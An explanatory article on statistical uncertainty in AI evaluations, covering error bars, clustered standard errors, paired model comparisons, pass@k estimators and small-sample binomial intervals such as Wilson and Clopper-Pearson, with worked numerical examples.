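# Standard errors and confidence intervals for AI evaluations based on sampled or partly labelled outputs

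## What does an error bar on an AI evaluation mean?

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system that produces a number, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly or the share of its replies that break a safety rule. Evaluators calculate that number from a limited set of questions and answers, so repeating the evaluation in the same way would usually give a slightly different result. An error bar is a range around the result that indicates how large such differences tend to be. The statistical methods behind it are old and come mostly from surveys and laboratory experiments. Applying them to AI models is fairly straightforward once the evaluator has decided what the number refers to and which chance features of the test could have changed it, but evaluators often don't state either.

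### 24 harmful outputs in 400

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a chat model gives harmful answers. The developer sends the model 10,400 prompts and keeps one answer to each. Each prompt is an *item*, the general word for a single prompt, question or task in an evaluation, and each answer is an *output*. A *score* is the number that an output receives, here 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Having people read all 10,400 outputs would cost too much, so human reviewers read a random sample of 400 and find that 24 are harmful. Their verdicts are *labels*, which are scores from a source that the evaluator treats as the truth. A second language model could score all the outputs cheaply. Such an automated scorer is called a *judge*, and because judges make mistakes, the developer still needs the labels.

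The *estimand* is the exact quantity the developer wants to know, which for now is the share of harmful outputs among these 10,400. The *estimate* is the value calculated from the labels. Here, 24 of the 400 labelled outputs are harmful, so the estimate is 6%, which corresponds to 624 of the 10,400.

The reviewers could repeat the process many times, each time drawing a new random 400 outputs from the same pile. If exactly 624 of the outputs in the pile are harmful, about two draws in three will contain between 20 and 28 harmful outputs, and occasionally a draw will contain 33. The *variance* of the estimate is its average squared distance from its own mean over all these repetitions. The *standard error* is the square root of the variance, which is the standard deviation of the estimate. Here it is 1.16 percentage points.

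*Bias* is the difference between the average estimate over the repetitions and the estimand. An estimate from a random draw of 400 outputs has none. But suppose the reviewers had read the 400 shortest outputs, and most of this model's harmful answers are long. The estimate would be too low, and reading a few hundred more short answers would hardly help. The standard error would not show this bias, because it measures how much the estimates vary, not how far their average is from the estimand.

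### How to read a 95% interval

A *confidence interval* is a range that a fixed rule computes from the data. The most common rule is to take the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 3.7% to 8.3% in the example. *Coverage* is how often the rule yields a range that contains the estimand. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) state that a 95% interval should contain the true accuracy in at least 95% of repeated runs of the evaluation procedure.

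The 95% is the share of ranges that would contain the true rate if we repeated the sampling many times and calculated a range the same way each time. It is often misread as the chance that the true rate lies between 3.7% and 8.3%, but the rate among the 10,400 outputs is a fixed number that either lies in that range or does not. Assigning a probability to this one range requires a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a stated belief about the rate before anyone saw the data. The 95% is also not the share of repeat evaluations whose estimates would fall inside this range. That share is only about 83%, because each repeat has its own sampling error.

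Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, thinks the distinction mostly does not matter. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) calls it pedantic for practical decisions and points out that the two kinds of interval usually converge on large datasets. That seems about right for 400 labels from a single planned draw. The distinction starts to matter when the procedure changes. A team that keeps labelling until the rate looks acceptable could also find 24 harmful outputs in 400 and report the same interval of 3.7% to 8.3%, but the coverage of its procedure could be well below 95%.

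Many published error bars extend one standard error to each side of the estimate, and such a bar covers the truth only about 68% of the time, compared with 95% for a 95% interval. In large samples, the estimates from repeated draws follow a normal distribution, which centres on the estimand if there is no bias. About 68% of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of its centre, and 95% lies within 1.96. A one-standard-error bar covers the truth whenever the estimate falls within one standard error of it. The shorter bar in the example, from 4.8% to 7.2%, therefore comes from a rule that misses the truth about one time in three.

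Arawjo illustrates the danger with a chart on which GPT-5.5 looks like the clear winner because its error bar doesn't overlap the others. The bars show one standard error, and when he roughly doubles them, they overlap. Even with the wider bars, overlap is a crude test of whether two models differ. If two models are equally good and their estimates are independent and equally precise, a gap at least large enough for one-standard-error bars to just touch would still occur about 16% of the time. For 95% intervals that just touch, Arawjo puts the figure at about 0.6%, so two such intervals can overlap a little and the difference between the models can still be statistically significant.

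### Which accidents does the bar include?

Several things in the example could have been different. The developer could have sent other prompts. The model could have given other answers to the same prompts, because a generative model samples each output from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt (Dobriban, 2025, *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*). The reviewers could have drawn a different sample of 400. They could also have labelled some outputs wrongly.

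The standard error of 1.16 points covers only the uncertainty from sampling 400 of the 10,400 outputs. It treats the outputs, and the label each would receive, as fixed. Suppose the reviewers miss one harmful output in five and never label a harmless one as harmful. A true rate of 7.5% would then appear as 6%. Labelling all 10,400 outputs would reduce the standard error to zero, but the estimate would still be 1.5 points too low.

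A model's answers can vary from run to run, which is easy to forget because a benchmark score looks like a fixed property of the model. Dobriban notes that setting a language model's temperature (the parameter that controls how random its choice of words is) to zero often makes the output deterministic. But Wu and colleagues cite work by Blackwell and others that found scores varying between runs even at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 review, lists hardware, the environment in which an AI agent acts, and the evaluation procedure itself as further causes of variation.

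Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the variance of an average score as the sum of a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. In his worked example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The choice of questions then contributes 1/12 to the variance of a single score, and the randomness of the answers contributes 1/6. With 400 such questions and one answer to each, the standard error is 2.5 points. An evaluator who holds the questions fixed and counts only the randomness of the answers gets 2.0 points. One who asks every question thousands of times averages that randomness away and gets 1.4 points, from the choice of questions alone. All three figures are correct, and a chart could report any of them as the standard error.

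Lowering the temperature does not solve this problem. Miller advises against lowering it merely to shorten the error bar, since that changes the model under test. It may also just turn randomness in the answers into variance between questions. In his example of a true/false test, the model at temperature zero gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4.

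In real benchmarks, the mixture can differ even between tasks with the same average score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) fitted a statistical model to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, reports that a set of these models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether a logical statement is valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when given the same question again, but their results varied more from one question to the next. If an evaluator used the same number of questions and repeats for both tasks and counted only the randomness of the answers, the table problems would get the shorter error bar.

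An error bar without a description is close to useless. Arawjo quotes the note under some recent Anthropic results: "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems." A bootstrap recalculates the score on many random re-draws of the data. He objects that readers can't tell from the note whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. Also, taken literally, "within problems" means that the list of problems stays fixed, so the bars don't measure uncertainty about how the model would do on other problems of the same kind.

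### Finite bank or superpopulation

Whether that is a defect depends on the estimand. The two main choices are the average over a *finite bank*, which is a fixed list of items or outputs, and the average over a *superpopulation*, which is the wider, unseen set from which the evaluator regards the tested items as drawn. NIST calls the corresponding performance measures "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy".

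In the example, the finite bank is the 10,400 outputs. The superpopulation might be every answer the model would give to prompts of this sort. The table shows the standard error for each estimand as reviewers label more outputs, assuming they judge 6% of the labelled outputs harmful at every sample size.

| Outputs labelled | Standard error, finite bank | Standard error, superpopulation |
|---|---|---|
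| 400 | 1.16 points | 1.19 points |
| 5,200 | 0.23 points | 0.33 points |
| 10,400 | 0 | 0.23 points |

With 400 labels the choice of estimand hardly matters, because the reviewers have seen under 4% of the pile. With all 10,400 labelled it matters a great deal. The developer then knows the rate in the pile exactly, whereas the rate over all similar prompts still has a 95% interval from about 5.5% to 6.5%. (The zero holds because the bank consists of outputs that already exist. If the bank were the list of prompts, and the estimand the model's average behaviour on them over many runs, the randomness of the answers would remain. NIST's "benchmark accuracy" keeps an interval for this reason.)

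Miller argues for treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a superpopulation, an infinite and unseen stock of questions. This allows an evaluator to study the underlying skill instead of performance on one particular list, and most readers of a benchmark want to know about that skill. Someone choosing a coding assistant, for example, has no interest in the 164 Python problems of the HumanEval benchmark as such. If a model solves 84% of them, its HumanEval score is exactly 84%, but as a measure of its skill at similar problems, that score has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points.

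Miller's interval assumes that test items were drawn at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. It also treats test items as a sample from a much larger conceptual set, but it found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items, and 7.0% used random sampling alone. Another 12.3% used whatever dataset was at hand. Most benchmarks' items were therefore not drawn at random, and for these Miller's interval shows the uncertainty that would exist if they had been.

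Wu and colleagues prefer the bank largely for this reason. They argue that curated test suites often include adversarial and extreme cases and need not resemble any population of user queries. They therefore treat the model's success or failure on each question as fixed but unknown, so the only randomness is in which questions the evaluator selects. The evaluator makes that selection with a random number generator, so the central assumption of random selection is true by construction. They add that new models keep arriving and the data shift over time. These changes can violate any assumption that results are independent draws from one stable source, but they don't change what an average over a fixed list means.

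A result about the bank alone supports a narrower claim than one about the superpopulation. An auditor who wants to know how many harmful answers a company sent out last Tuesday needs only the bank. A company deciding whether to release a model next month needs the superpopulation, and has to defend the assumption that its test prompts resemble next month's traffic. The choice can change the conclusion: NIST observes that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The familiar formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST lets evaluators choose between the two and asks them to state their choice explicitly, which seems the right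 policy.

### How often do evaluators report uncertainty?

Academic benchmark papers do not often report statistical uncertainty. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers and found that 16.0% of them, or about 71, "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". Arawjo gives the 16% figure in his post and again in a 2026 paper. That paper, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, describes it as the share of benchmark papers that report "any statistics", which is slightly broader than what the review measured.

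The vocabulary above also applies to the review itself. It covered six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing up to 2024, and 29 experts examined every paper that passed the screening. The 16.0% therefore has no sampling error as a description of those 445 papers, but it may well have labelling error. When the team had 46 of the papers reviewed a second time, agreement averaged 0.52 across all the questions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that industry labs release without peer review, so the figure is no guide to what AI companies do now.

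The evidence on how companies report error bars is anecdotal, as nobody seems to have counted how often they do so. Miller noted in 2024 that error bars were largely missing from question-and-answer tests. He named the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models as an exception, though he judged some of its intervals too narrow and others too wide. Two years later, Arawjo's impression is that error bars are more common, but nearly all are standard errors and many are not clearly labelled. Google DeepMind reported accuracy plus or minus standard errors for a mathematics system, and Scale AI gave a plus-or-minus figure that its full leaderboard labels only as a "range". The only report he found with clearly labelled 95% intervals came from METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete.

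Official bodies have begun to ask for more, but none of the documents discussed here is binding. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary guidelines in January 2026, and one of the draft's three sections covers analysing and reporting results. According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute ask evaluators to report confidence intervals and take steps to reduce the errors of automated judges. NIST's February report adds that evaluators should adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. In July 2026 a group of government institutes from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, issued guidance for outside evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language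 Models* (2026) recommends power analysis, which works out whether a test has enough items to detect a difference of a given size. It also recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Interpreting results is outside its scope. Arawjo complains that such guidance often does not name a method, and that the concrete advice that exists tends to assume a large benchmark and offer little to a team that has thirty test items or uses an automated judge in place of human reviewers.

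## How is the standard error computed when every output has a trusted label?

Many tests of AI models come with an exact way to check each answer. A multiple-choice exam has an answer key, and a programming test runs the model's code and checks the results. Every output then has a trusted label, so the uncertainty comes only from the choice of items and the randomness of the model's answers. The basic formula for the standard error assumes that the scores are independent of each other, but in many AI tests they are not.

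### The average of independent scores

Suppose an evaluator draws n items independently from a superpopulation, and the model's output on item i receives the score sᵢ. The estimate is the average score, s̄. The variances of independent scores add up, so the sum of n scores has n times the variance of a single score, Var(s). Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves Var(s)/n. The evaluator doesn't know Var(s) but can estimate it from the spread of the observed scores, which gives

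SE = √[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average because of the *central limit theorem*. According to the theorem, the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution, even if the individual scores don't. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred items.

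If every score is 0 or 1 and a share p of them are 1, the variance of a score is p(1 − p), and the formula becomes

SE = √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

A model that answers 300 of 400 questions correctly has p = 0.75 and a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 70.8% to 79.2%. Halving the interval's width would take a total of 1,600 questions.

The short formula makes the interval too wide for tests that give partial credit, because scores of exactly 0 and 1 have the largest variance of any scores between 0 and 1 with the same average. If half of the 400 answers score 1 and half score 0.5, the average is again 75%, but the standard error is 1.25 points. Miller found that the Llama 3 report used the short formula even for fractional scores, and so judged some of its intervals too wide.

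### Questions that come in groups

Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and multilingual tests ask the same question in several languages. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several of the questions about it wrong, so another question about that passage adds less information than a question about a new one. Statisticians call a group of related questions like these a *cluster*.

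Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, a technique from the social sciences. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from each score, adds up these differences within each cluster, and only then squares them:

SE(clustered) = (1/n) × √[ Σ over clusters of (sum of the cluster's differences)² ]

The square of a cluster's sum includes the product of every pair of differences in that cluster. If the model tends to get a passage's questions right or wrong together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If its answers within a passage are unrelated, the products cancel out on average.

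Suppose a toy test has four passages with three questions on each. The model gets 6 of the 12 questions right, so each score differs from the average by +0.5 or −0.5.

| Passage | Scores | Sum of differences | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | +1.5 | 2.25 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 1, 0, 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | −1.5 | 2.25 |

The squares add up to 5, so the clustered standard error is √5/12, or 18.6 points. Squaring the twelve differences individually gives a sum of 3 and a standard error of 14.4 points. If the model had got two passages entirely right and two entirely wrong, the clustered standard error would be 25 points, the same as for four independent questions.

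The correction can be large on real tests. Miller calculated the standard error with and without it for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, a factor of 3.05. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, which has just over three questions per passage, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

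The size of the correction depends on how big the clusters are and how alike the scores within them. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits Kish's 1965 work on surveys with the standard summary, the *design effect*. This is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. For clusters of equal size m it is about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

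where ρ, the *intraclass correlation*, is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Miller's MGSM figures imply a design effect of 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28, so the 2,500 questions are worth about 700 independent ones.

Clustering can widen the interval much more in tests that generate many questions from a few templates. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, derives its questions from a limited set of rules, and ρ averages 0.90 across 30 models. The design effect is about 40, the effective sample size is about 130, and a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.2 points becomes plus or minus 7.5. The benchmark therefore cannot separate three leading models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1) that score within a point of each other. Safety tests have the same problem. *What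 AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that their prompts often come from a modest number of templates and paraphrases.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how related problems affect the coverage of a confidence interval by repeatedly drawing tests of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when all 100 problems came from different templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% interval had about the same width in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

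Clustering the analysis helped, but a bootstrap that redraws whole templates, the resampling counterpart of clustered standard errors, still covered the truth only 85% of the time with ten templates. Ten templates give little information about how much templates differ. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum. For smaller tests, Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. That brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the tests that drew several problems from each template.

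Standard errors need to be clustered by subject only if the test's subjects were chosen at random. Qiu also grouped the MATH-500 problems by subject and difficulty. Ordinary intervals contained the true value only 58% of the time when each new test drew some of these groups at random, but 99% of the time when every test had the same mix. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, gives the general rule as clustering on the unit of randomisation, such as the passage.

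### Several answers to the same question

Evaluators often let a model answer each question several times. Write x for the model's average score on an item over endless repeats, and σ² for the variance of its single scores around x. With K outputs on each of n items, the variance of the estimate is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

where E[σ²] is the average of σ² over items. More outputs shrink only the second term, so the variance can never fall below Var(x)/n.

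The next table uses Miller's earlier example with 400 questions. The model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. The last column shows the result of wrongly treating all the outputs as independent items.

| Outputs per question | Correct standard error | Treating outputs as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 points | 2.50 points |
| 2 | 2.04 points | 1.77 points |
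| 4 | 1.77 points | 1.25 points |
| 10 | 1.58 points | 0.79 points |
| Unlimited | 1.44 points | 0 |

Four answers to each of 400 questions give a standard error of 1.77 points, while one answer to each of 1,600 questions would give 1.25 points with the same number of outputs. New questions therefore reduce the standard error more than repeated answers do, and repeats are mainly useful when good questions are scarce.

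The outputs on one item are another cluster. The easiest way to get a correct standard error is to average the K scores on each item and apply the ordinary formula to the n averages. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. With a ρ of 0.258, the 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. When a model repeats the same judgement, the extra outputs can add almost no information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one dataset.

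For some tests, the evaluator can eliminate the randomness of the answers. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the evaluator can use the model's probability of producing the right letter as the score. Miller recommends this wherever the model doesn't reason in writing before it answers.

Another mistake is to run the whole test a few times and report how much the overall score varied. Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this captures only the randomness of the answers, since every run uses the same questions. He cites the published intervals for Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents with fewer than 100 tasks, as an example. Those intervals would be fine if the estimand were the average on those particular tasks. A few runs also estimate the randomness of the answers poorly. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs,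 the variance estimate from the five overall scores was about 500 times as variable as one from the scores on each question.

When each prompt is sampled several times, evaluators must also choose whether to count prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes how the Claude 2 model card reported a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts. For one of the four, about half of the sampled responses had the problem. The rate per response matters because users receive individual responses, but it can't be calculated from the published count.

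### Comparing two models on the same items

Grouping by item makes a single model's average less certain, but it makes a comparison between two models more precise if both answer the same items. Suppose models A and B answer the same 400 questions. A gets 312 right (78%) and B gets 292 right (73%).

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 262 | 50 |
| A wrong | 30 | 58 |

The variance of the difference between their scores on one question is

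Var(s_A − s_B) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)

When the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, the covariance is positive and reduces the variance of the difference. The evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and applies the ordinary formula to the 400 differences, or the clustered formula if the questions come in groups. Here the standard error is 2.2 points, and the 95% interval for A's lead of 5 points runs from 0.6 to 9.4. If the evaluator ignores the pairing, the covariance is left out, the standard error rises to 3.0 points, and the interval runs from −1.0 to 11.0. The evaluator then can't tell whether A is better.

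The correlation between the two models' scores in this example is 0.47. Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular tests, so pairing usually reduces the standard error of the difference between two models' scores, and it requires no extra data.

The example also shows why overlapping error bars are a poor test of whether two models differ. The separate 95% intervals run from 73.9% to 82.1% for A and from 68.6% to 77.4% for B. They overlap by more than three points, yet the paired analysis finds a significant difference. Suppose instead that A alone was right on 75 questions and B alone on 55. Both models would have the same scores and error bars as before, but the interval for the difference would run from −0.6 to 10.6 points, which includes zero. Whether the difference is significant depends on how often the models disagree, which separate error bars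 don't show.

Pairing removes the variation in question difficulty that the two models share, but not the randomness of their answers, which is independent between models. Repeated outputs therefore help more in a comparison than in a single score. Wang analysed over a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, after pairing, the randomness of the answers usually contributes more than the choice of questions. For HumanEval and a model that solves half its problems, he estimates that an unpaired comparison with one answer per question can detect a difference of about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowers this to about 8, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. All his data come from tests of correctness, and he did not correct for clusters.

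A leaderboard compares more than two models, and each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of pairs, reduced this to 4.2%. In a real comparison of six small models on 1,497 questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and 3 after it. Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the comparisons share items, and Arawjo recommends methods that account for the shared items, such as the Romano-Wolf procedure.

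### How many items does a comparison need?

An evaluator can work out in advance how many items a paired comparison requires. The answer depends on the difference δ worth detecting, on the accepted rate of false alarms α, and on the *power*, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Miller gives the formula

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance, across items, of the difference between the two models' average scores. The σ² terms are the variances due to randomness in each model's answers, and the K terms are the numbers of outputs per item. For α = 5% and a power of 80%, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84.

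Suppose the evaluator wants to detect a difference of 3 points. Each model's average score is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, and the correlation between the two models is 0.5. Then ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24, which is 1/12. If there is no randomness in the answers, the comparison needs 727 questions. (Miller's paper has 1/9 in place of 1/12 and arrives at 969, but this appears to be a slip in the arithmetic.)

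Most current tests sample the model's answers, which raises the number of questions needed. With σ² at 1/6 for each model, the same comparison needs 3,634 questions with one answer per question, or 1,018 with ten. Both are far more than the 164 questions in HumanEval.

Clustering raises the required number of items further. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) multiplies the number of items by a design effect, which it calculates from the intraclass correlation of the differences between the two models' scores rather than of each model's scores separately. A hard passage may lower both models' scores without changing the gap between them, so the correlation of the differences can be much smaller.

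### pass@k

Some metrics are not simple averages of individual scores. The best known is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k outputs solves an item, averaged over items. It suits programming, where a user can generate several programs and keep one that works.

If the model solves an item with probability θ on each independent attempt, the item's pass@k is 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ. The evaluator doesn't know θ. With m outputs, of which y are correct, it is tempting to put y/m in its place, but for k above 1 the result is too low on average. The standard estimator, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces to OpenAI's Codex paper, counts combinations instead:

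pass@k = 1 − C(m − y, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from m, and C(m − y, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. Suppose one of five outputs is correct and k is 3. There are 10 ways to choose 3 outputs from 5, and 4 of them miss the correct output, so the estimate is 0.6. Putting y/m = 0.2 into the other formula gives 0.49.

This estimator is unbiased. It yields one number per item, so the evaluator can average these numbers and compute the standard error across items as before. The standard error needs more care when items are clustered. In Qiu's experiment, the widened intervals that worked for single answers covered the true value only 76% of the time for pass@16 with ten templates.

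The combinatorial estimator needs at least k outputs on every item, which becomes expensive when k is large. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) offer an alternative that needs fewer outputs. They assume that the items' success probabilities follow a mixture of up to four beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit the mixture to the counts of correct outputs and use the fitted curve to estimate pass@k for any k, with an approximate confidence interval.

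The intervals can be very wide. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, 95% intervals for pass@60 based on five outputs per problem averaged 25 points wide across 20 models. In one example with 3,600 science questions, also with five outputs each, they averaged 2.67 points. All the AIME intervals contained the combinatorial estimator's value from 80 outputs. This is limited evidence of good coverage, because the intervals include uncertainty from the choice of problems, but the 80-output values come from the same 30 problems. Tironi and colleagues recommend the combinatorial estimator whenever there are enough outputs to use it.

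The narrow interval also depends on the beta mixture being right, which the data can't fully check. A problem the model solves once in 1,000 attempts on average and one it can never solve will both almost always show 16 failures in 16 attempts. With 1,000 attempts, the model would solve the first at least once about 63% of the time. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that without an assumption about the distribution of success probabilities, m outputs per item do not generally determine pass@k for k above m, even with unlimited items.

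They measured the gap on public data with 10,000 outputs per problem. For four combinations of model and test, they worked out which failure rates at k = 1,000 were compatible with 16 outputs per problem. The highest compatible rate was 1.5 times the lowest in one case and over 2,600 times the lowest in another. Going from 16 outputs to k = 1,000 is a much longer extrapolation than going from 5 outputs to 60, and Tironi and colleagues' estimates came fairly close to the 80-output values. But Tironi and colleagues computed their intervals by assuming that the success probabilities follow a mixture of a known number of beta distributions. Singh and Singh therefore ask evaluators to report such forecasts separately from direct estimates.

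## Which intervals hold for small samples and for failure rates near zero?

All the intervals so far extend 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. This *normal interval*, or Wald interval, relies on an approximation that gets worse as the sample gets smaller or the rate approaches 0% or 100%. Safety tests often have small samples and failure rates near zero, because they can be expensive to run and a good model fails rarely.

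### No failures in 400 outputs

Suppose the reviewers in the opening example read 400 outputs and find none that are harmful. Then p is 0, the formula √[p(1 − p)/n] gives a standard error of zero, and the 95% interval is [0, 0], which wrongly implies that the model is never harmful. If the true rate were 0.1%, 67% of samples of 400 would contain no harmful output, and the interval would miss the true rate in those cases. Its coverage would be 33% instead of 95%.

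A better bound comes from asking which failure rates would make a clean sample surprising. If each output is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing n harmless outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 400 sampled outputs fails, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.746%. At any higher rate, a sample of 400 with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

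Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, and here it gives 3/400, or 0.75%. By the same rule, an evaluator needs about 3,000 outputs without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Ordinary sampling becomes impractical for much rarer failures.

The bound of 0.746% applies to the superpopulation. For the finite bank of 10,400 outputs, the same reasoning adjusted for sampling without replacement gives an upper bound of 76 harmful outputs, or 0.73%.

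Both figures assume that the outputs are independent. Suppose the 400 prompts came from 40 templates, and outputs from the same template were either all harmful or all harmless. The reviewers would have only 40 independent observations, and the bound would be 7.2%. An evaluator can normally estimate the intraclass correlation from the scores, but not when all 400 are zero, so the estimate has to come from another source, such as earlier tests with the same templates.

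### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys

When there is at least one failure, several intervals can replace the normal one. If X = 1 of n = 20 outputs is harmful, the estimated failure rate is 5%, and the normal interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, which includes impossible negative rates.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* extends the reasoning about clean samples to any number of failures. It keeps every rate at which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low, and it calculates the probabilities exactly, from the binomial distribution. The lower limit is the rate at which X or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which X or fewer would. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, writes the limits as

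lower = B(0.025; X, n − X + 1), upper = B(0.975; X + 1, n − X)

where B(q; a, b) is the value below which a share q of a beta distribution with parameters a and b lies. Most statistical software can calculate it. If X is 0, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

The *Wilson interval* also keeps the rates that the data don't rule out, but it uses the normal approximation. It differs from the normal interval in one step. The normal interval calculates the standard error once, at the observed rate, which is why it collapses when that rate is zero. Wilson's method recalculates the standard error for each candidate rate p and keeps p if the observed rate p̂ lies within z = 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

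[ X + z²/2 ± z × √( n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4 ) ] / (n + z²)

The centre of the Wilson interval is closer to 50% than the observed rate is. The *Agresti-Coull interval* approximates it with simpler arithmetic, by adding two successes and two failures to the data and then applying the normal formula.

The *Jeffreys interval* is Bayesian. Its *prior*, the starting belief about the rate, is the beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, and the limits are

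B(0.025; X + ½, n − X + ½) and B(0.975; X + ½, n − X + ½)

Another common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely and replaces each ½ in the formula with 1.

| 95% interval | 1 failure in 20 | 0 failures in 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.00% to 0.00% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.1% to 24.9% | 0.00% to 0.92% |
| Wilson | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.00% to 0.95% |
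| Jeffreys | 0.5% to 21.1% | 0.00% to 0.63% |
| Bayesian with uniform prior | 1.2% to 23.8% | 0.01% to 0.92% |

The choice of prior can matter a lot, as it does for the clean sample. The Jeffreys prior gives a 6.4% chance that the rate is below 1%, compared with 1% under the uniform prior, so the upper limit of its interval is much lower. The interval from the uniform prior doesn't contain zero. With 24 failures in 400, the choice of method matters less. The Wilson interval is then 4.1% to 8.8%, and the normal interval is 3.7% to 8.3%.

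### Guaranteed and average coverage

None of these methods has exactly 95% coverage at every true rate. The number of failures is a whole number from 0 to n, so each method has only n + 1 possible intervals, and its coverage jumps when the true rate crosses an endpoint of one of them. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) notes that this makes exact coverage impossible. A method can either guarantee at least 95% coverage at every rate or aim for 95% on average over the possible rates.

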